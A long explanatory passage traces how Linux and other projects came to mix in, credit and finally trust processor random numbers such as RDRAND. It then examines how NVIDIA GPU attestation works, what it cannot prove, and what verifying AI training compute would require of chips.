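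Tor, which hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through volunteers' relays, was one of the affected programs. Nick Mathewson, one of its developers, changed the code on 18 December so that no engine could replace the normal generator. He explained in *Never allow OpenSSL engines to replace the RAND_SSLeay method* (2013) that the RDRAND engine had ignored every attempt to seed it with more entropy. His argument for mixing sources did not depend on suspecting the NSA. Even for someone who did not consider RDRAND a likely risk, he wrote, the right response to a new source was "never to throw away all previously used entropy sources".

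Tor released the fix four days later, in version 0.2.4.20. According to the Tor Project's *Tor is released* (2013), users were affected only if they had a recent version of OpenSSL, one of two generations of Intel processor and Tor's hardware acceleration setting turned on, and if Tor had no saved state file, as on a first start. The developers advised anyone who had created a relay's or hidden service's long-term identity key under those conditions to discard it and make a new one. They described the random numbers as potentially poor and did not report that anyone had exploited them.

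OpenSSL's own fix took one line. Stephen Henson's change, *Don't use rdrand engine as default unless explicitly requested*, kept the engine available to programs that asked for it by name. The fix reached users in version 1.0.1f, and coderman (2014) complained that the release itself made no mention of it. Debian and Ubuntu added the fix to their own packages and told users about it, but according to coderman they did not warn people who might have created long-lived keys in the meantime. RDRAND was still not the default in OpenSSL 1.1.0, as Salz (2017) confirmed in *Is RDRAND the default engine in OpenSSL 1.1.0?*

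### Crediting

A kernel also has to determine when its pool holds enough entropy to generate keys. It cannot measure this, so it credits each source with a number of bits and treats the pool as ready when the total reaches a threshold, which is 256 bits in current versions of Linux.

Suppose a computer has just started and has collected 20 unpredictable bits from its devices. The processor then supplies 256 more, and the kernel mixes them in. If the kernel also counts all 256 as entropy, the total passes the threshold and programs can generate keys immediately. But if the processor is rigged, the attacker knows those 256 bits and needs at most 2²⁰ (1,048,576) guesses to find the other 20, which takes about a second at a million guesses per second.

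If the kernel mixes in the same 256 bits and credits none of them, the count stays at 20. Programs that need keys then have to wait for 236 more bits from other sources. A reader's comment on LWN's *Random numbers from CPU execution time jitter* (2015) gives a more extreme case, in which a kernel holds 8 real bits but counts 256 and generates a key. An attacker would need at most 256 guesses to find that key.

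Linux also mixes some values into its random pool without counting them as entropy (unpredictability). If two copies of a virtual machine (a simulated computer) start from the same saved snapshot, they have the same pool and generate the same random numbers, as Donenfeld explains in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*. The host software can give each copy a different identifier, and mixing it in makes their numbers diverge. Linux doesn't count the identifier as entropy because an attacker may know it.

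In November 2013 John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who had asked about the origin of Dual_EC_DRBG's constants, suggested that the Linux kernel stir in 128 fresh bits from RDRAND at every request without counting them toward its entropy estimate. If RDRAND was not rigged, no computer that had it would again create an RSA key pair from only 20 bits of entropy. Ts'o (2013) replied that Linux already did this. He was more worried about phones and other devices whose chips had no hardware generator and only coarse clocks, because an attacker could buy the same model and study its timing patterns.

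Anvin then added support for RDSEED to Linux. The kernel read it once a second, but Anvin credited only half of the entropy, "just in case". Ts'o found that the processor could still contribute 97% or more of the total, so he capped its share at half. Administrators who trusted the hardware more could let a separate kernel process refill the entropy pool from it and choose how much of its entropy to credit.

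### How many people a backdoor would need

The distinction between using RDRAND and relying on it puzzled some developers. In July 2018 Yann Droneaud asked why someone who had told the kernel not to trust the processor's generator would want it used at all. Ts'o (2018) gave his fullest explanation in reply.

He argued that putting an obvious backdoor into the core of a processor, such as the part that schedules instructions, would take more than one engineer or a very small group. Too many people would have to know or would notice something wrong, or the manufacturer's routine tests would expose it. In an earlier patch, he had put the number at hundreds of Intel engineers and noted that it would take only one with Snowden's conscience and courage to reveal the backdoor. He limited the presumption to US manufacturers.

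RDRAND was different because its circuit is small and self-contained, and its documented last step is AES encryption. A few people could replace the noise with an encrypted counter, and the change would be much easier to hide. Ts'o therefore accepted RDRAND only when the kernel mixed its output with other sources of randomness.

Mixing runs on the same processor, which could in theory recognise that the kernel had just read RDRAND and falsify the mixing step. Ts'o acknowledged that "if the CPU is actively conspiring against you, there really is no hope." He thought that someone who distrusted a processor that much should not use it. He would probably avoid one from a company controlled by a Chinese general or a Russian oligarch, but he left that decision to others.

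The evidence supports Ts'o's argument about RDRAND better than his argument about the rest of the processor. Becker and colleagues had already shown how to hide such a change in a generator's circuit. For the rest of the processor, Ts'o relied on a presumption about how chip companies work and gave no example. That presumption also fits a backdoor in every unit better than a special shipment for one customer, like the one the New York Times's source described.

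If Ts'o's argument about processors also applies to AI accelerators, an accelerator's root of trust would be an easier target than its arithmetic circuits. The root of trust is also small and self-contained, and its key has to stay secret, whereas users could notice wrong arithmetic.

Linux did not follow the policy everywhere. If the processor had RDRAND, the kernel used it alone to generate some short values, such as the starting numbers of internet connections and the "canaries" that help detect memory corruption. Ts'o said kernel code should not use the functions that generated these values to make keys.

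### Slow start-ups and Linux 4.19

Refusing to credit RDRAND delayed start-up on some computers. Programs can request random numbers through getrandom, a system call that does not return until the pool is ready. If a program calls it early, while little else is happening, the whole start-up can stall. In 2018, users of the Arch Linux distribution reported such delays in *crng init really slow*. A distribution is a packaged version of Linux, and its maintainers choose many of the kernel's settings.

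Some of the workarounds people found defeated the purpose of the policy. One Arch user pointed out that rng-tools, a popular tool, could get the system running by feeding RDRAND's output to the kernel, which then mixed it with more RDRAND output. The user asked for a simple option to trust RDRAND, and argued that Intel had much better ways to harm its customers than tampering with the random number generator.

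Fedora added a program that derives randomness from small variations in how long the processor takes to run code. Ts'o (July 2018) found this understandable but was not convinced. In his view, the program relied on the idea that a processor is so complicated that its timing must be random. Statistical tests could not show whether it was, for the same reason that they cannot show that RDRAND is trustworthy. In response, he had the kernel mix RDRAND output into any entropy such programs supplied.

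Three days later Ts'o proposed an option, RANDOM_TRUST_CPU, which let the processor's random number generator initialize the kernel's entropy pool by itself. It covered Intel, AMD and IBM processors. Ts'o (2018) expected little thanks from the distributions, because trusting a manufacturer could be "an emotional / political issue". The option spared kernel developers from deciding which companies and governments deserved trust and, as The Register's *Linux 4.19 lets you declare your trust in AMD, IBM and Intel* reported, left that decision to the distributions.

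Sandy Harris suggested a finer setting. In his own version, the person compiling the kernel chose how many bits of entropy, from 0 to 32, to assume in each 32-bit number from the hardware. Ts'o doubted that most people could use a numerical setting, and noted that his own option affected only the initial seeding.

With the option on, the generator might start from information that the manufacturer or a government also had, and this would remain true after start-up. In a later exchange on the list, Pavel Machek (2018) wanted the option's help text to explain this drawback, and asked whether a user would be safe after moving the mouse for ten seconds.

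Linux 4.19 included the option as a compile-time setting that was off by default. Kees Cook (2018) added a start-up setting, random.trust_cpu, so that users could override their distribution's choice without compiling a kernel. Arch turned the option on in its first 4.19 kernel. A user who tested it in October 2018 confirmed that it fixed the delay, then asked whether it should be the default when so many people distrusted their processor's vendor.

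By September 2019 most big distributions had turned on CONFIG_RANDOM_TRUST_CPU, according to documentation quoted in the Arch request *enable CONFIG_RANDOM_TRUST_CPU* (2019). Debian was among them. If a remote machine still stalled, Debian advised pinging it continuously until it became reachable, because the arriving traffic added entropy. Kicksecure's *Entropy, Randomness, /dev/random vs /dev/urandom, Entropy Sources, Entropy Gathering Daemons, RDRAND* reproduces the advice.

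### Crediting by default

On 5 June 2022, Donenfeld (2022) proposed turning the option on by default, along with a similar one for seeds passed on by the bootloader, the program that starts the kernel. He had first written to the kernel maintainers of Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Debian, Ubuntu, Gentoo, Arch, NixOS, Alpine, SUSE and Void to ask why some trusted RDRAND, some the bootloader and some both. There was little debate. Some maintainers had missed the bootloader option, and one had been waiting for a way to turn it off at start-up. He reported that by the end every major distribution enabled both options.

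The new default therefore changed little in practice. Donenfeld wrote that he had started without a strong opinion, and he offered to drop the patch if Ts'o disliked it. He listed arguments on both sides, including that Microsoft and Apple also trusted the hardware, which he labelled "Bandwagon". He expected some people to question his integrity for proposing less paranoia.

Donenfeld's main technical argument was that the kernel now passed everything from RDRAND through a cryptographic hash function. This also closed the exception for short values that Ts'o had described. A rigged processor could no longer steer the kernel's output without reversing the hash. Hashing resolves the concern about how the kernel mixes its sources but, as Donenfeld acknowledged, it cannot add entropy to a pool that has too little. RDRAND could still draw on a set of values small enough for an attacker to list,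 or it could be defective.

For that case he relied on the other sources. The kernel keeps collecting from them whatever the setting, and usually has a lot of uncredited entropy. Even if RDRAND returned only zeros, an attacker would have to model every other source accurately. The kernel also reseeds its generator 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds after start-up, so entropy from the other sources soon reaches the output.

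Ard Biesheuvel, another kernel developer, reviewed the change and argued that the kernel already depends on the firmware to copy its code into memory correctly and on the processor to carry out each instruction as documented. He saw no reason to treat faults in random number generation differently, and said developers should work around them as they do with other faults. Donenfeld included this argument in his final version. Valsorda had been blunter, calling Linux's refusal to count the processor's random numbers "puzzling mistrust in the CPU it runs on".

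Ts'o and Biesheuvel agreed that users have to trust the processor but disagreed about how far. Biesheuvel's argument works well for accidental faults but is weaker against a deliberate backdoor, because it does not address Ts'o's point that a small circuit with unpredictable output is easier to rig than the rest of the chip, and the rigging is harder to notice. Donenfeld replied that someone able to rig the processor would probably attack something other than the random number generator. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence to test it.

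On 1 November 2022 Donenfeld proposed removing the compile-time options because almost everyone enabled them and having two ways to set the same thing confused people. The change turned on both kinds of trust by default. Version limits in a NixOS configuration change by Markus Theil indicate that it took effect with Linux 6.2. Since then, users who do not want to rely on the processor have had to add random.trust_cpu=off to the kernel's boot parameters.

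### Who still objects, and what remains of the change

Some distributions never adopted the new default. Kicksecure, a security-focused version of Debian, ships a setting that stops the kernel from counting the processor's random output as entropy at start-up. In *40 distrust cpu*, its developers say that nobody can audit the hardware and that it may contain weaknesses or a backdoor. They cite the New York Times's Bullrun documents and the message in which Donenfeld argued for the opposite default.

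In May 2022, Vitaly Chikunov (2022) proposed that ALT Linux, a Russian distribution, credit entropy from the processor and the bootloader. Another developer, Andrey Savchenko, asked him not to enable this for everyone. When a third developer remarked that a world where you cannot trust your CPU is horrible, Savchenko answered, "The concept of trust is not binary." He was willing to run programs on the processor, but not to rely on RDRAND for sensitive material.

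After the kernel removed the compile-time option, Savchenko (2025) raised the matter again on 11 February, proposing that all of ALT's bootloaders turn off trust in both sources. He cited a recently published AMD vulnerability and, for Intel, the Snowden documents. He wrote that it was hard to see the default as anything but a backdoor. He accepted that machines running hundreds of containers (isolated groups of programs) might start more slowly. Their administrators could remove the settings, at the expense of some security.

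Savchenko's position is close to Linux's policy before 2018, which the start-up setting still allows. With trust turned off, the kernel still mixes in RDRAND but waits for other sources to reach the threshold. FreeBSD's kernel also still reads the hardware, so its developers had to check their code after the Zen 5 fault.

The projects therefore mostly kept using the hardware but stopped relying on it to be trustworthy. Current Linux weakens this protection by default in the first seconds after start-up. The processor alone can supply the 256 bits of entropy the kernel requires, so programs no longer have to wait for other sources. The pool may well contain enough trustworthy entropy by then, but the kernel has not counted it.

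The gap matters most on a machine with few other sources, such as a small virtual machine. It also matters for long-lived keys, because reseeding protects the numbers that the kernel produces later but cannot repair a key that a program has already saved. FreeBSD's developers worried about this kind of key at the Malta meeting. A new server typically creates the key that identifies it to remote users the first time it starts, when its pool is emptiest, and may keep that key for years.

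## How an AI accelerator attests to its own state

Linux can use a processor's random number generator without fully trusting it, because the kernel mixes its output with other sources of randomness. A verifier who relies on a signed report from an AI accelerator has no equivalent protection, because the report is only as trustworthy as the secret key inside the chip and the company that put it there.

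NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, introduced this kind of attestation with its Hopper data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell. It built the feature for cloud customers. Before a hospital sends patient records to a rented GPU, for example, it wants evidence that the cloud company cannot read them.

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes the general method in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The vendor issues a certificate for the key inside a device, and a verifier checks the device's signed claims against a policy and decides what the device may do. NVIDIA's scheme works this way, with several more layers.

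### From the fused key to the signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key, the Device Identity Key, into each GPU's fuses, which are circuit elements that can be set only once. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself) or the host computer. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

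When the GPU starts, a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor runs a program from read-only memory. The program checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run, and that firmware checks the piece after it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this sequence for Hopper and Blackwell. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the first processor's firmware earlier, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*.

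The GPU then derives a second key, the attestation key, from the fused secret and from measurements of certain firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the firmware. In outline,

a = F(u, h),

where u is the fused secret, h stands for the firmware measurements, F is a one-way calculation and a is the private attestation key. Altered firmware gives a different h and therefore a different key. As long as the altered firmware cannot read u, it cannot reproduce the key that goes with the approved version.

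The certificates form a chain of five, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues extracted from an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The GPU uses its identity key to sign the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key. An NVIDIA provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate. The remaining certificates, in ascending order, are the authority's own, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates. The driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU, supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces the one it receives with its own copy.

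To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU includes the nonce in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains 64 records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record holds the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs all of this with the attestation key.

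### The verifier's check

The verifier checks the signatures up the chain and uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. Revocation matters because the certificates may never expire in practice. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999.

Next, the verifier checks the signature on the report and reads the version numbers. It downloads NVIDIA's lists of expected hashes for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signatures on the lists, and compares the lists with the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, NVIDIA leaves it to the customer or the customer's management software to mark the GPU as ready for work.

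Customers can send the report to NVIDIA's verification service or run a verifier themselves. Intel offers a service that checks a server's processor and GPUs together. By default, it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is down. Intel's optional local verifier doesn't forward the evidence, but it still gets the expected hashes and the certificates' status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also has software that caches this data on a customer's premises. A local verifier therefore reduces dependence on NVIDIA's servers, but it still checks a report from NVIDIA's hardware against data NVIDIA supplies.

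NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the check can return, which in the current version is 31 entries for each GPU. These include whether the certificates are valid, whether the nonce and hashes match, whether secure boot is on and debugging is off, and which GPU model and individual chip produced the report. No entry covers how many operations the GPU has performed, what AI model it trained or how long it ran. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so the usual report comes before the work that a verifier of training compute would care about.

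The report also leaves out some of the software that controls the GPU. In a forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that the check still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the server's main processor. The user concluded that the processor's own attestation would have to cover the driver.

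### The protected processor

A GPU receives its data and instructions from the server's main processor, or CPU, so protecting the GPU alone would achieve little. Intel writes that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE", or trusted execution environment, the industry's term for hardware that provides confidential computing. For confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell, the CPU must come from Intel or AMD and support that company's form of it.

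The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the operator. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys on an H100. Data then passes between the CPU and GPU encrypted, through ordinary memory that the operator can see. Someone who broke into the virtual machine would control the driver and could get at the data before encryption. Gu and colleagues point out that such a break-in undermines the GPU's protection too.

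A complete check therefore involves two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. They depend on different manufacturers, and the verifier has to trust both.

This will change with NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin. A full rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, all designed by NVIDIA, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing extends across the whole rack. The CPUs have their own confidential computing features, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Customers would no longer need to trust Intel or AMD, which removes one possible point of failure. But the CPU's and GPU's reports would then both depend on NVIDIA, so the change wouldn't help a verifier worried mainly about NVIDIA or a government with power over it.

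### What Blackwell added

The main advance from Hopper to Blackwell concerns work that spans several GPUs, as training a large model does. Hopper's first software releases allowed only one GPU in a confidential virtual machine. A later mode allowed eight, but the traffic between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, remained unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute this to performance. NVIDIA's white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, states that Blackwell encrypts NVLink too, for up to eight GPUs. It has dedicated circuits for the purpose that work at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

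NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to encrypt the connection to the CPU directly in hardware, without passing data through shared memory. This needs a compatible CPU and supporting software, which have been slower to arrive. Gu and colleagues noted that both generations still used shared memory with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux 6.19 added initial support for the direct method in February 2026.

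Confidential mode now slows inference (running a finished model) only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on the H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss of about 1 to 3% on B200 GPUs with well-configured software. The loss was larger for training on eight GPUs, at 10 to 13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its performance.

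Confidential mode also disables performance counters, the circuits that record in detail what a GPU is doing, because an attacker could use them to infer the customer's activity. Someone trying to measure training compute would want much of the same information.

### What outside researchers could establish

Much of this account depends on NVIDIA's own descriptions. The most thorough outside examination is by Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, who presented it at the 2026 MLSys conference. They studied a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine.

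They began with little documentation. NVIDIA had published overviews of the system, but these showed the GPU's security processors mainly as boxes in diagrams. Its patents gave more detail, but in legal language broad enough to cover many possible designs. When a user asked on NVIDIA's forum, in the thread *About CE and SEC2*, how two of the components worked together, the reply was "Unfortunately, we do not document these further."

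The researchers therefore added logging to the open source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted the calls that its closed software made to an encryption library, and compared the results with the patents. This let them reconstruct the certificate chain, the contents of the report and the list of session keys.

The team also tested some of NVIDIA's claims directly, including that confidential mode hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, from the server's operator. They tried to read all 4,194,304 positions in the relevant address range. About 333,000 returned a value other than zero or an error code in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. The team could not find out what most of those 1,042 positions were for, and asked NVIDIA to explain why they needed to stay visible.

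In their tests of data transfers, the recent software encrypted most bulk data and commands but left some control information, completion signals and timing exposed to the operator. In some cases the operator might be able to interfere with operations as well as observe them. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. The team could not assess the path that carries customers' own programs and data, because the software that manages it is closed, and calls its account of that path "reasoned speculation".

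Gu and colleagues also could not determine which part of the chip signs the report. NVIDIA said in a 2023 talk that the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but its patents describe a different processor, SEC2, doing so. According to the forum reply on the boot sequence, a third, the GPU System Processor, does the signing. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the first two irrelevant to security, since both are inside the part of the GPU that a customer has to trust anyway. That is reasonable if the adversary is the cloud operator, but someone who doubted NVIDIA itself would need to know which circuit handles the key to inspect that circuit.

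NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver and its attestation tools, the latter under the Apache 2.0 licence, though commercial use of the whole system requires a paid licence. The GPU's firmware remains closed, as do the main libraries through which programs use the GPU. NVIDIA lists firmware encryption among the security features it added before Hopper, and encryption presumably also makes the firmware harder for outsiders to study. Outsiders can therefore examine how the standard verifier checks a report, but not how the GPU produces one. Dual_EC_DRBG had a similar limitation, because its public algorithm did not show who held the secret number.

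### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that someone with the private attestation key signed this nonce together with these measurements, and that the key's certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root. To conclude that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running the approved firmware and behaving as documented, the verifier must make three further assumptions.

Attestation relies on the assumption that no copy of the signing key exists, because anyone with a copy could sign a false report that the verifier would accept. NVIDIA says that the key fused into the GPU never leaves it, and that in its network switches only the attesting components have access to their keys. Outsiders cannot confirm either statement.

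NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, allow the company to collect information about a customer's GPU, "including device unique identity key pair and device certificates". A key pair normally includes the private key, but the phrase may be loose wording for the public key, and it is not evidence that NVIDIA keeps copies of private keys.

Other hardware designers do plan for leaked keys. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, describes a way for operators to add their own secret after delivery, which protects them if someone in the supply chain has already extracted the original.

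Attestation assumes that NVIDIA signs only honest firmware. A matching hash shows that the GPU loaded the firmware NVIDIA approved, but not what that firmware does. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. It adds that a hash nobody can interpret doesn't help if a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. The same reasoning applies to a chip vendor. If NVIDIA signed firmware that misreported the GPU's state and published that firmware's hash as the expected value, every step of the check would succeed.

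Attestation cannot show that a GPU's silicon matches its design, because the GPU's own circuits take the measurements. A chip with a hardware Trojan and a genuine key could produce the same report as an unaltered chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur present attestation as the way to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing". It can confirm that a chip holds an NVIDIA key and reports approved firmware, but the customer still has to trust NVIDIA and its manufacturers about the underlying circuits. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing is meant to withstand. That exclusion may be acceptable to a cloud customer, because the operator has a business to protect. A verifier of training compute has more reason to worry, because the party it suspects of cheating has physical possession of the chips.

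### How this compares with RDRAND

The two technologies do different jobs, and the evidence about each comes from separate sources. The comparison below is therefore an inference.

| | RDRAND | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware involved | One small, self-contained circuit | A fused key and a few small processors with their firmware |
| Secret | Internal values that fresh noise replaces at least every 512 blocks | An identity key that lasts for the life of the chip |
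| What outsiders can check | Whether the numbers look random | Whether the signature, certificates and hashes are valid |
| What would escape the check | Someone else can predict the numbers | Someone else can sign reports, or approved firmware misreports |
| Who is harmed | The chip's user | The verifier, perhaps to the operator's benefit |
| Protection from a second source | Mixing | None of the same kind |

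The main similarity is that the output in both cases cannot show whether the hardware is trustworthy. Ts'o's imaginary chip, which outputs an encrypted counter, would pass every practical statistical test, and a report signed with a copied key would pass every cryptographic test. The attestation check may look stronger because it gives a definite yes or no, but that answer covers only the signature.

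Ts'o's argument that a few insiders could rig RDRAND's small, separate circuit also applies to attestation, at least in part. Attestation involves more components and more firmware, so altering a circuit or writing firmware that gives false reports might take more people. Copying keys might take very few, depending on how NVIDIA generates and handles them at the factory.

A copied key would also be harder to detect than a rigged random number generator. To rig RDRAND, someone has to change the circuit or its microcode, and a thorough inspection might find the change. Copying a key changes nothing on the chip, so an inspector could confirm that every transistor in the GPU matched the design and still not know whether a list of keys existed elsewhere.

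Attestation also relies on random numbers, because whoever creates a GPU's identity key needs them. If those numbers came from a rigged or faulty generator, an attacker might be able to work out the key without access to the factory.

Experience is a poor guide in both cases because people notice some failures much more readily than others. AMD's Zen 5 fault was noticed because RDSEED returned far too many zeros. With attestation, operators will quickly report a fault that makes a good chip fail, since the Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong result could condemn hardware worth millions. They have no such reason to report a fault that lets a bad chip pass, so it may go unreported for years.

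### Why mixing does not help

Mixing protects Linux because a random number needs only one good source, and the kernel does not have to identify which one it is. Combining attestation reports does not give the same protection, because a true report cannot correct a false one. If a GPU reports that it is running approved firmware when it is not, hashing that report together with an accurate one from the CPU produces a number that is no use to the verifier. Comparing the reports does not help much either, because the CPU's report covers the CPU and the virtual machine and contains no independent observation of the GPU's firmware.

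A second source could also help if it were a separate instrument that measured the same fact. If its result differed from the GPU's report, the verifier would know that something was wrong. But the verifier would then have to find out which source was wrong, and the check would work only if whoever falsified the report did not also control the instrument.

A verifier could collect attestation reports without counting them as proof, roughly as Linux uses RDRAND's output without counting it as entropy. But Linux can wait for entropy from other devices, while the verifier would need another way to find out what the GPU is running.

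### Recomputing the arithmetic

The accelerator's main work is easier to check. A GPU that trains a model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Anyone with the inputs can calculate the correct answer on another machine, just as a program can check the result of a processor's AES instruction. That machine can come from a different manufacturer, so the check need not depend on NVIDIA.

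There is one complication. An AES result is either right or wrong, but GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit number format, the representable values near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

GPUs divide long sums among many circuits, and different GPU models may add the pieces in different orders. Two machines can therefore give slightly different answers even if no one has tampered with them. The verifier has to accept any result within a small margin, and someone might hide small, deliberate changes within that margin. Requiring every machine to follow the same order of steps would narrow the margin but usually slow the computation.

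The check does not have to cost as much as the original calculation. Suppose a GPU claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. A shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm picks a random list x of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Bx) = Cx.

This takes about 3n² steps, compared with n³ for multiplying the matrices the ordinary way. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of a trillion. In exact arithmetic, one test misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so 20 tests with fresh random lists would miss it less than once in a million. The guarantee is weaker with rounded numbers because the verifier again has to allow a margin for error.

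No similar calculation exists for an attestation report. The verifier would need the private key to recompute the signature, and could then forge reports too.

When used to check training compute, recomputation can confirm that the calculations a developer disclosed are correct, but not that the developer disclosed all of them. A GPU could run declared work one week and undeclared work the next, and the first week's results would still be correct.

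## What verifying training compute would require of the chip

Recomputing declared work cannot reveal work that a developer left out, so a verifier also needs an estimate of everything the developer's chips did. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that, a share known as its utilisation. The total is

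10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is about three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. It is about a third of 10²⁶, the level above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). The example is invented, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same speed for NVIDIA's H100.

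A verifier would need evidence for each of these numbers. It would also need to know how much of the work went into this particular model, because the formula counts all of it toward that model.

| Number | Value in the example | Main evidence | Does the evidence rest on attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | Sales and shipping records, inspection | Partly, because a chip can prove its own identity but not the absence of others |
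| Top speed | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Vendor's specification, tests on samples | No |
| Utilisation | 40% | Developer's logs, counters on the chip | Yes, if the verifier uses the chip's counters |
| Time | 90 days | Billing, logs, electricity records | Only if the chip keeps a signed record throughout |
| Share used for this model | 100% | Code, data, saved copies of the model | Yes, in the on-chip proposals |

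### The evidence for each number

Each GPU has its own key, so a verifier could count the chips that answer a request for attestation, but this count could not rule out the existence of others. To find those, the verifier would need sales records, inspections and satellite images, and the records have large gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes from this count that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 would be enough for ten clusters like the one in the example. The paper also reports that satellites reliably detect only data centres with more than about 10,000 chips as powerful as an H100, so this cluster would be a borderline case.

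A verifier might doubt the top speed a vendor publishes for its chip if the vendor and the developer came from the same country and could be colluding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests two ways to check the figure, neither of which uses attestation: comparing the chip with others of known speed or, for a more precise answer, taking samples apart and scanning them.

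The speed also depends on the number format. Shavit's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. In the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that older NVIDIA chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that the new Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast. A rule that limits operations therefore has to specify how to count operations on shorter numbers.

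Utilisation is the hardest number to establish. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from under 1% to around 90%, and there is no simple way to work it out even from physical measurements of the chip. If the developer in the example claimed 12% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 9.3 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold.

At 100% utilisation the cluster would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a verifier who was sure of the chip count, the speed and the time could rule out a breach of a 10²⁶ limit without any report from the chips. If the chips might have used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the maximum would rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ and the verifier could no longer rule out a breach. In either format, whether the cluster exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold depends on utilisation.

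The H100 already has counters that record its operations, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a determined cheat. Confidential mode turns them off. A counter would also include repeated work, because developers often recompute intermediate results when that is quicker than storing and retrieving them. A rule would have to specify whether the repeats count.

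How long a chip ran is easier to check, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and a working chip uses electricity whether or not its operator is honest. The usual attestation, made at startup, adds little to this check.

The chips may also have split their time between several jobs. If half the work in the example served customers or trained a different model, this model's training compute would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. To tell which operations belong to which model, a verifier needs information about the code and data, which is hard to get from outside the chip. The on-chip proposals focus on this problem.

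### Stored weight snapshots

In 2023, Shavit published an early, detailed proposal that relies on a model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so developers spread them across many chips, and the weights on each chip change with every training step.

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware would pause the work at random times, copy the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and compute a hash of them. The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in a different model beforehand.

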